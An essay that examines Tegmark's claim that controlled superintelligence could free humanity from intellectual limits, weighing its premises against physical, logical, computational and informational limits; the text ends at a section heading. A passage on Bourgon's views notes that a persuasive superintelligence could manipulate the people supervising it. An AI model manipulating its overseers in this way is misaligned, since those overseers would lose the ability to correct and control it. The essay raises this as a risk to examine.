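# Could superintelligent AI lift humanity's intellectual limits, and what kind of control would that require?

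## What is the claim, and what does it assume?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence (AI) that would outperform people, including large groups of experts, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology. In July 2023 he told the Guardian that if people "can build and control superintelligence", they could quickly go from "being limited by our own stupidity" to being limited only by the laws of physics. MIT News reprinted his remark that this "could be the greatest empowerment moment in human history".

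The interviewer, Steve Rose, wrote two articles for the newspaper that week. *Five ways AI could improve the world* (Rose, 2023) collected best-case scenarios for the 6 July issue, and the newspaper promised a companion, *Five ways AI might destroy the world*, for that Friday. Tegmark was describing a good outcome rather than predicting one. He introduced his remark as "the positive, optimistic scenario", so it almost certainly belongs to the best-case article.

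The remark says what would follow if people both built superintelligence and controlled it, so it can be true even if they never do. Tegmark's later positions are consistent with it. The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025) recounts that he went on American radio in October 2025 to explain superintelligence, after Nobel laureates had signed a statement asking for a ban on it until experts agree that developers can make it safely. He has also argued for "tool AI", systems that deliberately lack at least one of high capability, generality and autonomy so that people stay in charge. Someone can hold these positions and still believe what he told the Guardian, because a controlled superintelligence could be enormously valuable even if nobody yet knows how to control one.

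### The terms

Definitions of superintelligence differ in how much they require. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, gives the most exact recent one. It compares the system with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outperform them on virtually any task, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The definition limits the experts' technology because otherwise they could build a superintelligence and have it do the task, and no system could ever outperform them.

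To count as superintelligent, a system must perform at a high level across many domains. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, do not qualify because each excels in only one. Genewein and colleagues regard current models as already superhuman in many respects but still not general enough. Their examples of what AI had done by 2026 include a proof about the equations of fluid flow and candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how much computation a certain logic problem needs.

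The word "limited" in Tegmark's sentence also needs care, because an activity usually has many limits and only one or two of them matter at any moment. A binding limit is one that holds back an outcome now, so relaxing it improves the outcome, while relaxing a different limit does not. Suppose a laboratory produces one finding for each good hypothesis it tests on its microscope. Its researchers think of two such hypotheses a month, and the microscope has room for ten tests. Ideas are the binding limit, so a colleague who doubles the supply of hypotheses doubles the findings, while a second microscope would go unused. If a neighbouring laboratory has the same microscope but thirty hypotheses waiting to be tested, a brilliant new colleague won't increase its findings until it buys another microscope.

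In both laboratories, the number of findings equals the number of hypotheses or the number of tests, whichever is smaller. If the laboratory that lacked ideas gets ten times as many, going from two to twenty, its findings rise only fivefold, from two to ten, because the microscope now limits it to ten tests. Real laboratories are less rigid, since a clever researcher can get more out of an old instrument or design a cheaper one. A main disagreement between optimists and sceptics is how far cleverness can replace equipment, time and money.

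An intellectual limit exists because nobody has worked out how to do something that the laws of nature allow, while a physical limit comes from those laws themselves. In *Constructor Theory* (2012), the Oxford quantum physicist David Deutsch points out that a chemical reaction between three molecules of hydrogen and one of nitrogen can never yield three or more molecules of ammonia. Three ammonia molecules contain nine hydrogen atoms and the ingredients supply only six, so no degree of intelligence could remove this physical limit. A chemist who gets only one molecule of ammonia from the same ingredients may face an intellectual limit, because the laws of nature allow two.

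Many limits are neither intellectual nor physical in this sense, such as a queue for a microscope, a research budget, a law against an experiment, or two governments' refusal to cooperate. Tegmark's sentence mentions only stupidity and physics.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the end point of technological progress "technological maturity", meaning capabilities close to the best that physics allows. How far present technology is from that point is a question for physics and engineering, and the distance differs greatly between fields.

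### Where the idea comes from

The British mathematician Irving John Good made most of Tegmark's argument, including the "if", about six decades earlier. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) expected that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that people would then hand over "all the problems of science and technology" to machines. He thought this would lead to utopia or extermination depending on how the machines dealt with the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

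*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo has noted that people who repeat the sentence often leave out this condition.

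Good supposed that the machine would explain how to control it, not that people would work this out before switching it on. That helps only if the machine is already docile and truthful enough for its explanation to be trusted. Starting from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, Good proposed valuing an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much. But he also wrote that "the sign is uncertain", because the human race might become redundant. Control would therefore affect whether the value was a gain or a loss, but not how large it was.

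In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that if scientific and technological effort does not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He named two ways it could be false. A technology might be consistent with physical law but so difficult that people could never develop it, even with endless effort, or people might never get round to developing a technology that they could have developed.

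The conjecture sets no date and does not require superintelligence. On this view, humanity approaches the limits of physics anyway, given enough time and no catastrophe, and AI mainly changes the speed, so the word "quickly" matters in Tegmark's sentence. Superintelligence would do more than save time only on problems that are permanently too hard for unaided people, which is Bostrom's case of a technology that people never reach however long they try.

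Deutsch denies that such cases exist. He argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* that any physical transformation anyone can describe is either forbidden by the laws of nature or "achievable, given the right knowledge". Eliason reproduces the passage in his notes on the book, and the newsletter post *Travelling at the speed of light* quotes the argument for it. If no technology could ever bring about some transformation, whatever its makers knew, and yet no law forbade it, that permanent failure would be a testable regularity in nature. Deutsch says that all regularities in nature have explanations, and that the explanation of this one would be a law of nature or a consequence of one. A law would then forbid the transformation, which contradicts the assumption that none did.

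Much depends on the assumption that every regularity has an explanation, and anyone who thinks some facts have none will reject it. Even a reader who accepts it gets less from the principle than it first seems to offer, because Deutsch includes the available time and resources in the description of each transformation. Curing a disease within a month at a single laboratory bench may be impossible, while curing it within twenty years in a thousand laboratories is achievable. The principle covers both cases but gives no way to determine which one applies. *Constructor Theory* gives an example of how much equipment a possible task can require, noting that the simplest device that turns hydrogen atoms into one Higgs particle may well be an accelerator kilometres across.

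The phrase "given the right knowledge" also leaves open whether anybody can get that knowledge. In an interview with Horgan, *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, Deutsch said that only the laws of physics are an insuperable impediment to creating it. An obstacle that takes three centuries to overcome is not insuperable, so this claim gives little assurance to someone who wants results within a lifetime.

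Deutsch's optimism is about people and doesn't depend on machines. Deutsch (2007) wrote in *About Whether Solutions in General Are Possible* that the laws of physics contain no "anthropocentric spite" that limits how far humans can improve. He rejects the view of the biologists John Haldane and Richard Dawkins, who saw no reason to expect human brains to understand everything in the universe. If Haldane was right, overcoming some intellectual limits will take a mind better than a human one. If Deutsch is right, people could overcome every such limit unaided, and superintelligence would let them do it sooner.

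Tegmark joined these strands in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. He treats intelligence as information processing by elementary particles, and told the Guardian, in a remark MIT News reprinted, that "there's no law of physics" against building machines more intelligent than people. Impett, in *Prometheus Wired*, a hostile review of the book, complains that Tegmark treats physical law as the only limit on human ambition and dismisses the practical difficulty of constructing a superintelligence. The complaint is fair up to a point, because the absence of a physical prohibition shows that superintelligence is possible, but not that anyone can build it soon. Progress in AI has since weakened the complaint, as the mathematical results of 2026 show.

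### The five premises

Tegmark's sentence is short enough to hide how many separate things have to be true. Set out in full, the argument has five premises.

1. Intelligence is the binding limit. What mainly keeps people from, say, curing a cancer is that nobody has worked out how. If this is false, additional intelligence achieves little, like the brilliant colleague in the laboratory with the long queue for its microscope.

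2. AI can relax that limit. Somebody can build a system that works out what people have failed to work out. If this is false, ignorance remains the obstacle, and knowledge goes on growing at about the pace that people and their present tools can manage.

3. Mainly physics then remains. Once knowing how is cheap, no other constraint stops progress well short of what nature permits. If this is false, capability still grows, but it grows only until it meets the next constraint, which might be a slow experiment, a scarce material or a lack of agreement.

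4. People can control the AI. They can direct it, limit it, correct it and stop it, including when it would act otherwise. If this is false, the new capabilities exist and serve whatever the system aims at, which may not include human welfare or human survival.

5. That control brings the gains to humanity. The people in control use the system well and others share in the results. If this is false, a few people may escape their old limits while everyone else stays where they were, or loses ground.

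"Build and control" covers only the second and fourth of these premises, and Tegmark assumes the other three. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) makes more of the human side explicit in a parallel conditional, where he supposes that people develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and make good use of its powers. That wording reflects his warning in the 2009 essay that it is "far from a conceptual truth" that greater technological capability makes things go better. Tegmark (2017) raised a related difficulty about the fifth premise in an essay, writing that people who have no idea what future they want are unlikely to get it.

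Premises 1 and 3 can be partly true, and how far they hold varies by field. A proof in pure mathematics needs little besides thought, whereas a new medicine has to be tested on patients over time. If premise 3 failed in medicine, a smaller version of the claim would still hold, perhaps still a very large one. Genewein and colleagues, who take the prospect of superintelligence seriously, describe it as "neither omniscient nor omnipotent" and say that nobody can be certain it would cure ageing or restore the climate. A failure of premise 4 could do harm as well as reduce the benefit, and this is where Good's uncertain sign applies. The truer the first three premises are, the more powerful the uncontrolled system would be, and the more harm it could do.

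"Control" covers several abilities, from shutting a system down to shaping its goals, and the argument may not need all of them.

### Who accepts the conditional

People who are alarmed about superintelligence often agree with Tegmark's conditional. Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit focused on the danger that advanced AI could cause human extinction. In a 2026 interview with Spencer Greenberg on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?*, he said it would be great to have a superintelligence "that we could actually properly steer to positive ends". He means a system at least as capable as the one Google DeepMind's researchers describe, since he compares the gap between it and people to the gap between an average person and a mouse.

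Bourgon in effect defended the first premise by arguing that almost all of the greatest improvements in human welfare came from people applying their intelligence to new technologies and to solving problems. He added that people, companies and countries often cannot do what they want because they lack the human capacity for some kind of work, and that a superintelligence would remove that bottleneck. The historical argument shows that intelligence was necessary for those improvements, but not that it was the limiting factor each time, because better instruments, more capital and larger markets developed alongside the ideas.

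Greenberg objected that the smartest people do not run the world, and asked Bourgon why we should expect intelligence to achieve so much. Bourgon answered that the objection relies on a bookish sense of "intelligence". He counts persuasion and strategy among the abilities that a superintelligence would have, and sees no reason why a machine should be good at mathematics and bad at dealing with people, as some humans are. This makes premise 1 easier to defend, since a system that can persuade and negotiate can work on social obstacles as well as technical ones. It also makes premise 4 harder to defend, because such a system would be very good at persuading the people who are supposed to supervise it.

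Bourgon questioned whether "it even make[s] sense to say that you can control a superintelligence". Even if one could be controlled, he worried that whoever controlled it would probably have a decisive advantage over every other actor in the world, and he could imagine both individuals and states finding that attractive. On his account, achieving premise 4 would endanger premise 5.

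## How far is human capability from the limits set by physics?

The laws of physics constrain intelligent beings "regardless of their motivations, culture or technology", as the futures researcher Anders Sandberg (1999) wrote in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*. A superintelligence could therefore take people only as far as those laws allow, and Tegmark's promise is worth most if the limits are far off. Physicists can write the limits on computation and energy as formulas and compare them with present-day figures, but nobody can do this for most other things that people want.

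### Computation

A computer that erases a bit of information must give off some heat. When it resets a bit to 0, its memory no longer records whether the bit had been a 0 or a 1. But at the level of individual particles, the laws of physics never turn two different states into the same one, so the difference has to persist somewhere. It ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that this heat is at least

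E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit.

Current chips use far more energy. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), a study of the standard transistor technology, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of that year, uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation on 16-bit numbers. Each operation erases many bits, so dividing this figure by Landauer's minimum for one bit would overstate the gap. On their leanest assumptions, a 16-bit operation switches about 480 transistors. If each switch used only Landauer's minimum, the operation would take about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. The H100 uses roughly 500,000 times that.

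*Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a much larger gap for language models, a factor of 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ per token (a word or piece of a word). That figure implies a minimum of only a couple of dozen erased bits per token, whereas today's models perform around 10¹² operations to produce one. Efficiency could improve by that much only if someone found a way to produce the same token while erasing so few bits.

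Ordinary (CMOS) chips can't close most of either gap. Ho and colleagues estimate even odds that efficiency gains in CMOS will stop after another 200-fold improvement, give or take a factor of about five. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the limit closer, at about 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, which would allow only a sevenfold gain over the H100. The energy needed per operation has fallen by a factor of more than a trillion since the 1940s, but the decline is now slowing.

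Going much further would take a machine that computes without erasing information, because Landauer's bound applies only to erasure. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done this way. The computer keeps every intermediate result, copies out the answer and then runs all its steps backwards to return to its starting state. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) explains that such a computer would still use some energy, because it has to erase bits to correct errors and prepare fresh memory.

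Speed has a separate limit, which Seth Lloyd calculated for a one-kilogram computer in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). A quantum system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a clearly distinguishable state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. Flipping a bit is such a change, so a computer can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. Lloyd set E to the entire energy equivalent of a kilogram, mc², or about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which gives a limit of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵, some 35 powers of ten fewer. Counting the thousands of elementary steps inside each arithmetic operation narrows the gap by a few powers of ten.

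Lloyd's computer would have to turn all its matter into energy, and he compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* later set a stricter limit, lower by three powers of ten for computers that work in parallel and by nine for those that work one step at a time. For ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus, Lloyd gives a figure of about 10⁴⁰ operations per second, still 25 powers of ten above the H100.

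In a few respects, engineers are already at or near the physical limits. Lloyd notes that small quantum computers already flip bits as fast as the energy in their gates allows. Light travels only 16 centimetres during one tick of an H100's clock, so the speed of light already restricts how far apart a fast computer's parts can be.

### Energy

A mass m can yield at most mc² of energy. *Our Next Billion Years*, an extract from Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, compares everyday processes with this limit. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) calculates nuclear yields from the masses of the particles involved.

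| Process | Share of mc² released | Joules per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Burning diesel | 0.00000005% | 4.5 × 10⁷ |
| Splitting uranium (fission) | 0.092% | 8.3 × 10¹³ |
| Fusing deuterium and tritium | 0.375% | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Matter falling towards a black hole with the fastest possible spin | 42% | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| Complete conversion | 100% | 9.0 × 10¹⁶ |

Fission releases almost two million times as much energy per kilogram as diesel. The absolute limit, converting all of a fuel's mass to energy, is only about 1,100 times higher than fission and about 270 times higher than fusion. Even that remaining gain may be hard to achieve. Antimatter would convert completely on meeting ordinary matter, but there is no natural supply to mine, and making it takes at least as much energy as it gives back.

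The amount of energy available leaves much more room than the yield per kilogram. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, put world energy use at 633 × 10¹⁸ joules a year, which is about 2 × 10¹³ watts. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, or 19 trillion times as much. If energy use grows by a fraction g each year, the time it takes to reach the Sun's output is

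t = ln(3.8 × 10²⁶ / 2 × 10¹³) / ln(1 + g)

The numerator is about 30.6. At 2.5% growth the denominator is 0.0247, so the answer is about 1,240 years. If energy use doubled every year, it would be about 44 years. Yearly doubling only illustrates how the formula behaves, since actual growth averaged 2.1% a year between 1964 and 2024. Whether AI could speed up growth that much depends on how quickly machines can build more machines, which is a question for the models of growth.

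Steady growth in energy use can exhaust even vast fuel supplies quickly. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the deuterium in the oceans, used as fusion fuel, holds 1.58 × 10³¹ joules. That would last 25 billion years at today's rate of energy use, but only about 820 years if use grew by 2.5% a year.

### Waste heat

Long before then, the Earth would be too hot to live on. Almost all the energy that people use ends up as heat, and the planet can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space, which it does faster as it warms. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, derive the warming from this balance:

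ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1]

Here T₀ is the present average temperature, 288 kelvin. Q is the waste heat per square metre, S is the incoming sunlight (1,360 watts per square metre) and A is the share of sunlight the Earth reflects, about 0.3. Today Q is 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added.

Balbi and Lingam consider two thresholds. Rapid warming of about 6 degrees might cause a global collapse of biodiversity, and at about 42 degrees the planet could start losing its water to space. For these values, the formula gives the following times from today.

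| Threshold | Energy use compared with today | Years at 2.5% growth | Years at yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 degrees of warming | about 510 times | about 250 | 9 |
| 42 degrees of warming | about 4,300 times | about 340 | 12 |
| The Sun's whole output | about 19 trillion times | about 1,240 | 44 |

This simple model treats the planet as a single average surface. When Balbi and Lingam checked it against climate simulations of waste heat in the United States and western Europe, it gave 0.36 degrees, compared with 0.44 to 0.54 in the simulations. That is reasonable agreement, though at heat levels far below either threshold. Under exponential growth, even a large error in the threshold changes the date of reaching it only a little. Cutting waste heat tenfold would delay reaching each threshold by about 93 years at 2.5% growth.

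Solar power adds less heat than other sources that release energy on Earth, since sunlight would have warmed the planet anyway, but dark panels absorb light that the ground or clouds would have reflected. With perfectly black panels, the extra heat is about 30% of the power they collect, so using them would postpone the 6-degree threshold by roughly 50 years. Covering the whole planet with them would warm it by about 27 degrees. Collecting sunlight in space and beaming the power down would add still more heat. Wind, water and tidal power may add no direct heat, but Balbi and Lingam leave open whether these sources alone could supply a civilisation whose energy use kept growing exponentially. A civilisation that used most of the Sun's output would have to do so away from the Earth.

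The heat limit also restricts computing. If Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter ran at 10⁴⁰ operations per second at room temperature, and erased one bit per operation with Landauer's minimum heat, it would give off about 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than 160 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Such a machine could run on this planet only if it avoided nearly all erasure, although neither Lloyd's limit nor Landauer's rules it out by itself.

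### What physics permits and what people can reach

Armstrong and Sandberg use the term "exploratory engineering" for working out which techniques are compatible with known physics and could plausibly come within human reach. They admit that the first is much easier to show than the second. A calculation can show that a device breaks no physical law, but showing that people could build it requires a path from present tools to the device, with each tool along the way buildable from the one before. Lloyd similarly warns that people may never reach the limits he describes, however ingenious they are.

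A Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that surrounds a star and captures its light, shows how wide this second gap can be. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008) puts the mass of one built from a planet like Jupiter at 2 × 10²⁷ kilograms, about 10²² times that of the International Space Station. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that scale alone is no obstacle if machines can build more machines. Starting from 500 tons of self-copying equipment, about 72 doublings would be enough. But the design they give as a conservative example, published by Robert Freitas in 1980, needed 500 years to make one copy, so 72 doublings would take 36,000 years. Physics permits both fast and slow versions, and the difference between them depends on engineering that nobody has done.

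To judge what humanity could achieve, Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people can eventually reproduce anything that occurs in nature, and that machines can do any task a person can. The first assumption is well supported for some goals. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, as *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) notes, while a single H100 GPU draws up to 700, so very energy-efficient intelligence is clearly possible. But nature offers no example of a Dyson sphere, and Genewein and colleagues include such spheres, along with the uploading of human brains, among the things that nobody can be certain a superintelligence would achieve.

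We can't measure how far medicine is from a physical limit on ageing, because nobody has derived a maximum human lifespan, or the least effort needed to keep a body in repair, from the constants of nature. Physicists can bound a computer's speed because they can count its operations and know how energy restricts them. Thermodynamics doesn't require a body to wear out, since a body takes in energy and can use it for repairs, but that doesn't show that a treatment exists. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, suggests that molecular nanotechnology might let people halt and reverse ageing. Because forecasts of technology have a poor record, he thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of such breakthroughs in our time below about 1%. This is a reason to keep the possibility open, but it is little evidence of what biology allows.

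The size of a gap also doesn't show why it exists. People use a tiny fraction of the Sun's output partly because they don't know how to collect more, but also because collectors cost money and few buyers need that much power. The figures for computation and energy leave a lot of room for the third premise to be true, but they are no evidence for the first, that intelligence is the binding limit. Logic, chaotic systems and the time experiments take could also stop progress well before it reaches these physical limits.

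### How high the ceiling might be

Bostrom tried to set a lower bound on what an advanced civilisation could do, using only technologies "for whose feasibility a strong case has already been made". He took the local supercluster of galaxies to contain 10¹³ stars. If each star could support ten billion people, there would be room for 10²³ people at a time. The civilisation could instead run simulated minds on computers powered by the stars. He estimated that each star could power 10⁴² operations per second and that simulating a brain would take 10¹⁷, which gives 10³⁸ minds.

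The computing part of this estimate is less extravagant than it looks. Performing 10⁴² operations per second with the power of a star like the Sun would require about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. That is about 1,900 times the efficiency of an H100 and about nine times the most that Ho and colleagues expect from CMOS, though the two kinds of "operation" are not quite the same. It is still about 100,000 times below Landauer's limit, assuming each operation erases one bit. Building the structures around the stars, and travelling there to do it, are much further from anything people have done.

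Sandberg's blog post *What kinds of grand futures are there?* lists things that "appear to be physically possible". They include rich-country levels of wealth or better for ordinary people, health and lifespans far beyond evolved limits, a population of at least ten trillion in the solar system, and more than 10¹⁰⁰ computations. The list excludes infinite matter, energy, computation or survival, and Sandberg thinks faster-than-light travel is unlikely. He estimates that our galaxy alone could hold at least 10²⁹ people. That is a million times Bostrom's figure for biological humans in the whole supercluster, because Sandberg allows far more people around each star. These estimates depend heavily on their assumptions, but even Bostrom's cautious one is more than ten trillion times the present population.

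In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues that humanity will reach Earth's material and ecological limits first. He writes that the planet lacks the resources to give eight billion people an American standard of living, and that at 10% annual growth China, America and Europe would soon run out of land, water, energy and almost everything else. This contradicts the first item on Sandberg's list, and neither author supports his claim with a calculation.

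On energy, at least, Fukuyama's claim about living standards looks too strong. Ten times today's energy use would be about a thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and by Balbi and Lingam's formula its waste heat would warm the planet by about 0.1 degrees. Carbon emissions and shortages of land and water are more serious, but they depend heavily on how people produce things, and a superintelligence might supply better methods. His point about growth is stronger. If energy use also grew by 10% a year, waste heat alone would reach the 6-degree threshold in about 65 years, and no improvement in power stations would delay that for long. Economic growth at that rate could continue only if it did not depend on using more energy, or if much of industry moved into space.

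## Which limits would remain however intelligent the system?

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that would constrain even a superintelligence. Physical bounds, such as Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit, are only one of the six, whereas under premise 3 physics is the main obstacle once know-how is easy to obtain.

| Limit | Example | What intelligence can still do |
|---|---|---|
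| Fundamental physics | Signals cannot outrun light | Approach the bound, which is usually far off |
| Logic | No program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop | Settle many individual cases |
| Computational complexity | Perfect chess needs too large a search for any computer | Find very good moves without the full search |
| Incomplete observation | Nobody can measure the whole atmosphere exactly | Choose better measurements and plan for surprises |
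| Real time | A five-year drug trial takes five years | Run fewer trials, or simulate part of the work |
| Physical manipulation | A factory takes time and energy to build | Design quicker ways to build |

Genewein and colleagues concede that a list of such limits seldom shows whether a particular feat, such as simulating a whole human brain, is possible. Premise 3 depends on how often each limit prevents something people want.

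### Questions that no method can always answer

A computer program either finishes or runs for ever. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict which will happen in every case. Suppose such a program, H, existed. A programmer could then write another program, D, that reads the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program will stop when given its own text as input. D then does the opposite of what H predicts, running for ever if H predicts a stop and stopping if H predicts an endless run. When D receives its own text, H's prediction about D is therefore wrong either way, so H cannot exist, however intelligent its designer.

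Kurt Gödel had proved a related result in 1931. If a consistent set of axioms is rich enough for arithmetic and a machine can check its proofs, then there are statements about whole numbers that the axioms can neither prove nor disprove.

Both theorems rule out a single method that works every time, but they don't rule out solving most individual cases. Engineers who need to know that an aircraft's control program will respond in time don't need H, because they can write the program in a restricted form and prove how it behaves. It is hard to name a medicine or a machine that people lack because some question is undecidable.

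### Problems that take too long to compute

Other questions can be answered by a method that always works but takes too long. In the travelling salesman problem, the goal is to find the shortest route through n cities, and the best known general methods need roughly 2ⁿ steps. For 100 cities that is about 10³⁰ steps, which would take an H100 chip some 40 million years. Each extra city doubles the time, so a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more cities in the same time.

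These figures describe the worst case. Specialised programs have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of points, because real maps have a structure that lets a program discard most routes without examining them. Genewein and colleagues make the same point about chess. A superintelligence could not play provably perfect chess, because the search would be impossibly large, but existing engines play superbly using rules of thumb and a small search.

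Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the number of possible outcomes in the real world grows so quickly that no physical computer could evaluate them all. This is a good argument that no machine could always make the best possible decision. It is a weaker argument that no machine could make much better decisions than people, since people don't evaluate all the outcomes either.

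To show that complexity prevents a system from doing something useful, a sceptic would need a problem that is hard to solve even approximately. Genewein and colleagues note that theorists know much less about such problems, and that often the only way to learn how good an approximation can be is to find it and run it. Code-breaking is the clearest case where hardness limits what can be done, because code designers choose problems whose typical cases are hard.

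### Two results from the autumn of 2026

Complexity theorists have proved few lower limits on computing time, so they often rely on assumptions. One of the most useful is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions. Each condition gives a value for each of three variables, and at least one of the three must match. The task is to find out whether any setting of the variables meets every condition.

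Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. Cleverer methods reduce this to 2^(cn) for some c below 1. According to the hypothesis, no method can get c below some fixed value above zero.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced on 26 October 2026 that its model had refuted the hypothesis. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Apart from a factor that grows only as a power of the puzzle's size, the new algorithm takes

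2^(C × n × log log n / √log n)

steps, where C is a constant. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the running time eventually falls below 2^(cn) for any fixed c. OpenAI also supplied a proof, for a slightly weaker bound, in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A rival company published its own refutation in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). One of its internal models had found the core algorithm on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens with no human input.

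Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives reasons why experts had believed in limits of this kind. In the post, Bill Gasarch, who runs the blog with Fortnow, shares notes he wrote two years earlier on why several well-known problems are believed to have no fast solution. His first reason each time is that many people had looked for one and failed, which he says is not mathematical evidence. For 3-SAT, the failure reflected what people had managed to think of, so the supposed limit was intellectual.

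Its removal has not made any real computation faster. The fraction in the exponent shrinks so slowly that it is still about two-thirds when n reaches 10³⁰. Stefan Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (the conditions described above). That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Fortnow adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because rewriting that problem as 3-SAT adds too many variables. The removal does affect other limits, because theorists had shown that many problems must be hard if the hypothesis was true. Those problems may still be hard, but the hypothesis no longer supports that conclusion.

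A month later, another AI result established a limit instead of removing one. It concerned multiplying two matrices, which are square tables of numbers with n rows and n columns. The schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications, and mathematicians tried for decades to lower the exponent. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) recounts the last steps. Google DeepMind lowered it to 2.37117 in August, and OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in October. In late November OpenAI proved that every method built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division needs at least n^2.25 / 2 multiplications or divisions, so no such method can lower the exponent further.

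For matrices with 10,000 rows, that minimum is 500 million, compared with a trillion for the schoolbook method. No superintelligence will get below it using only those four operations. The proof doesn't cover Boolean circuits, which work on individual bits, although Gasarch thinks the same limit probably applies to them. He had considered that someone might improve on 2.25, but it "never occurred" to him that anyone would prove it optimal. Such a proof is also useful in practice, because researchers can learn from it where to stop looking.

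P versus NP, the most famous question about computing limits, remains open. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, and P is the class it can also solve quickly. "Quickly" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If the two classes were the same, a computer could in principle quickly find a proof of any theorem that had a reasonably short one. Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that none of the many results OpenAI released in early October brought an answer closer.

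Whether P equals NP might matter less in practice than it once seemed. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow asks what, apart from breaking codes, people could do if P equalled NP that they can't already do by other means. He says examples are running out. If he is right, even a proof that P and NP differ would do little to weaken Tegmark's promise.

### Chaos and missing information

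Some forecasts fail for lack of information, however good the reasoning. In a chaotic system such as the weather, a small error in the starting measurements grows until it swamps the forecast. Suppose the error doubles every d days. If it starts at size e, and the forecast becomes useless when it reaches size E, the forecast lasts for

T = d × log₂(E / e)

days. Instruments that are a thousand times more accurate divide e by 1,000. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, they buy only about ten more doublings. With a doubling time of two days, chosen here purely for illustration, forecasts would reach 20 days further ahead, and another thousandfold improvement would add another 20.

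Extending the forecast by a whole year would require measurements about 10⁵⁵ times more accurate. Someone who now locates a parcel of air to the nearest metre would have to locate it to within 10⁻⁵⁵ metres, while a proton is about 10⁻¹⁵ metres across. A longer doubling time would reduce the improvement needed, but each additional year would still multiply the required accuracy by the same factor.

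A superintelligence could still improve forecasts, because some of today's errors come from imperfect models and badly placed instruments. It could also find plans that don't need the forecast. Averages can remain predictable when details are not, so an engineer can design a bridge for the storms of the next fifty years without knowing when any of them will come. A chaotic system is also sometimes easier to steer than to predict. Frequent small corrections can keep it on course if someone can measure it and push it faster than the errors grow, which nobody can do with the weather.

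Lost information is a harder limit to overcome. If nobody recorded a conversation and everyone who heard it has died, no amount of reasoning will reliably recover the exact words.

### Concepts that nobody has formed yet

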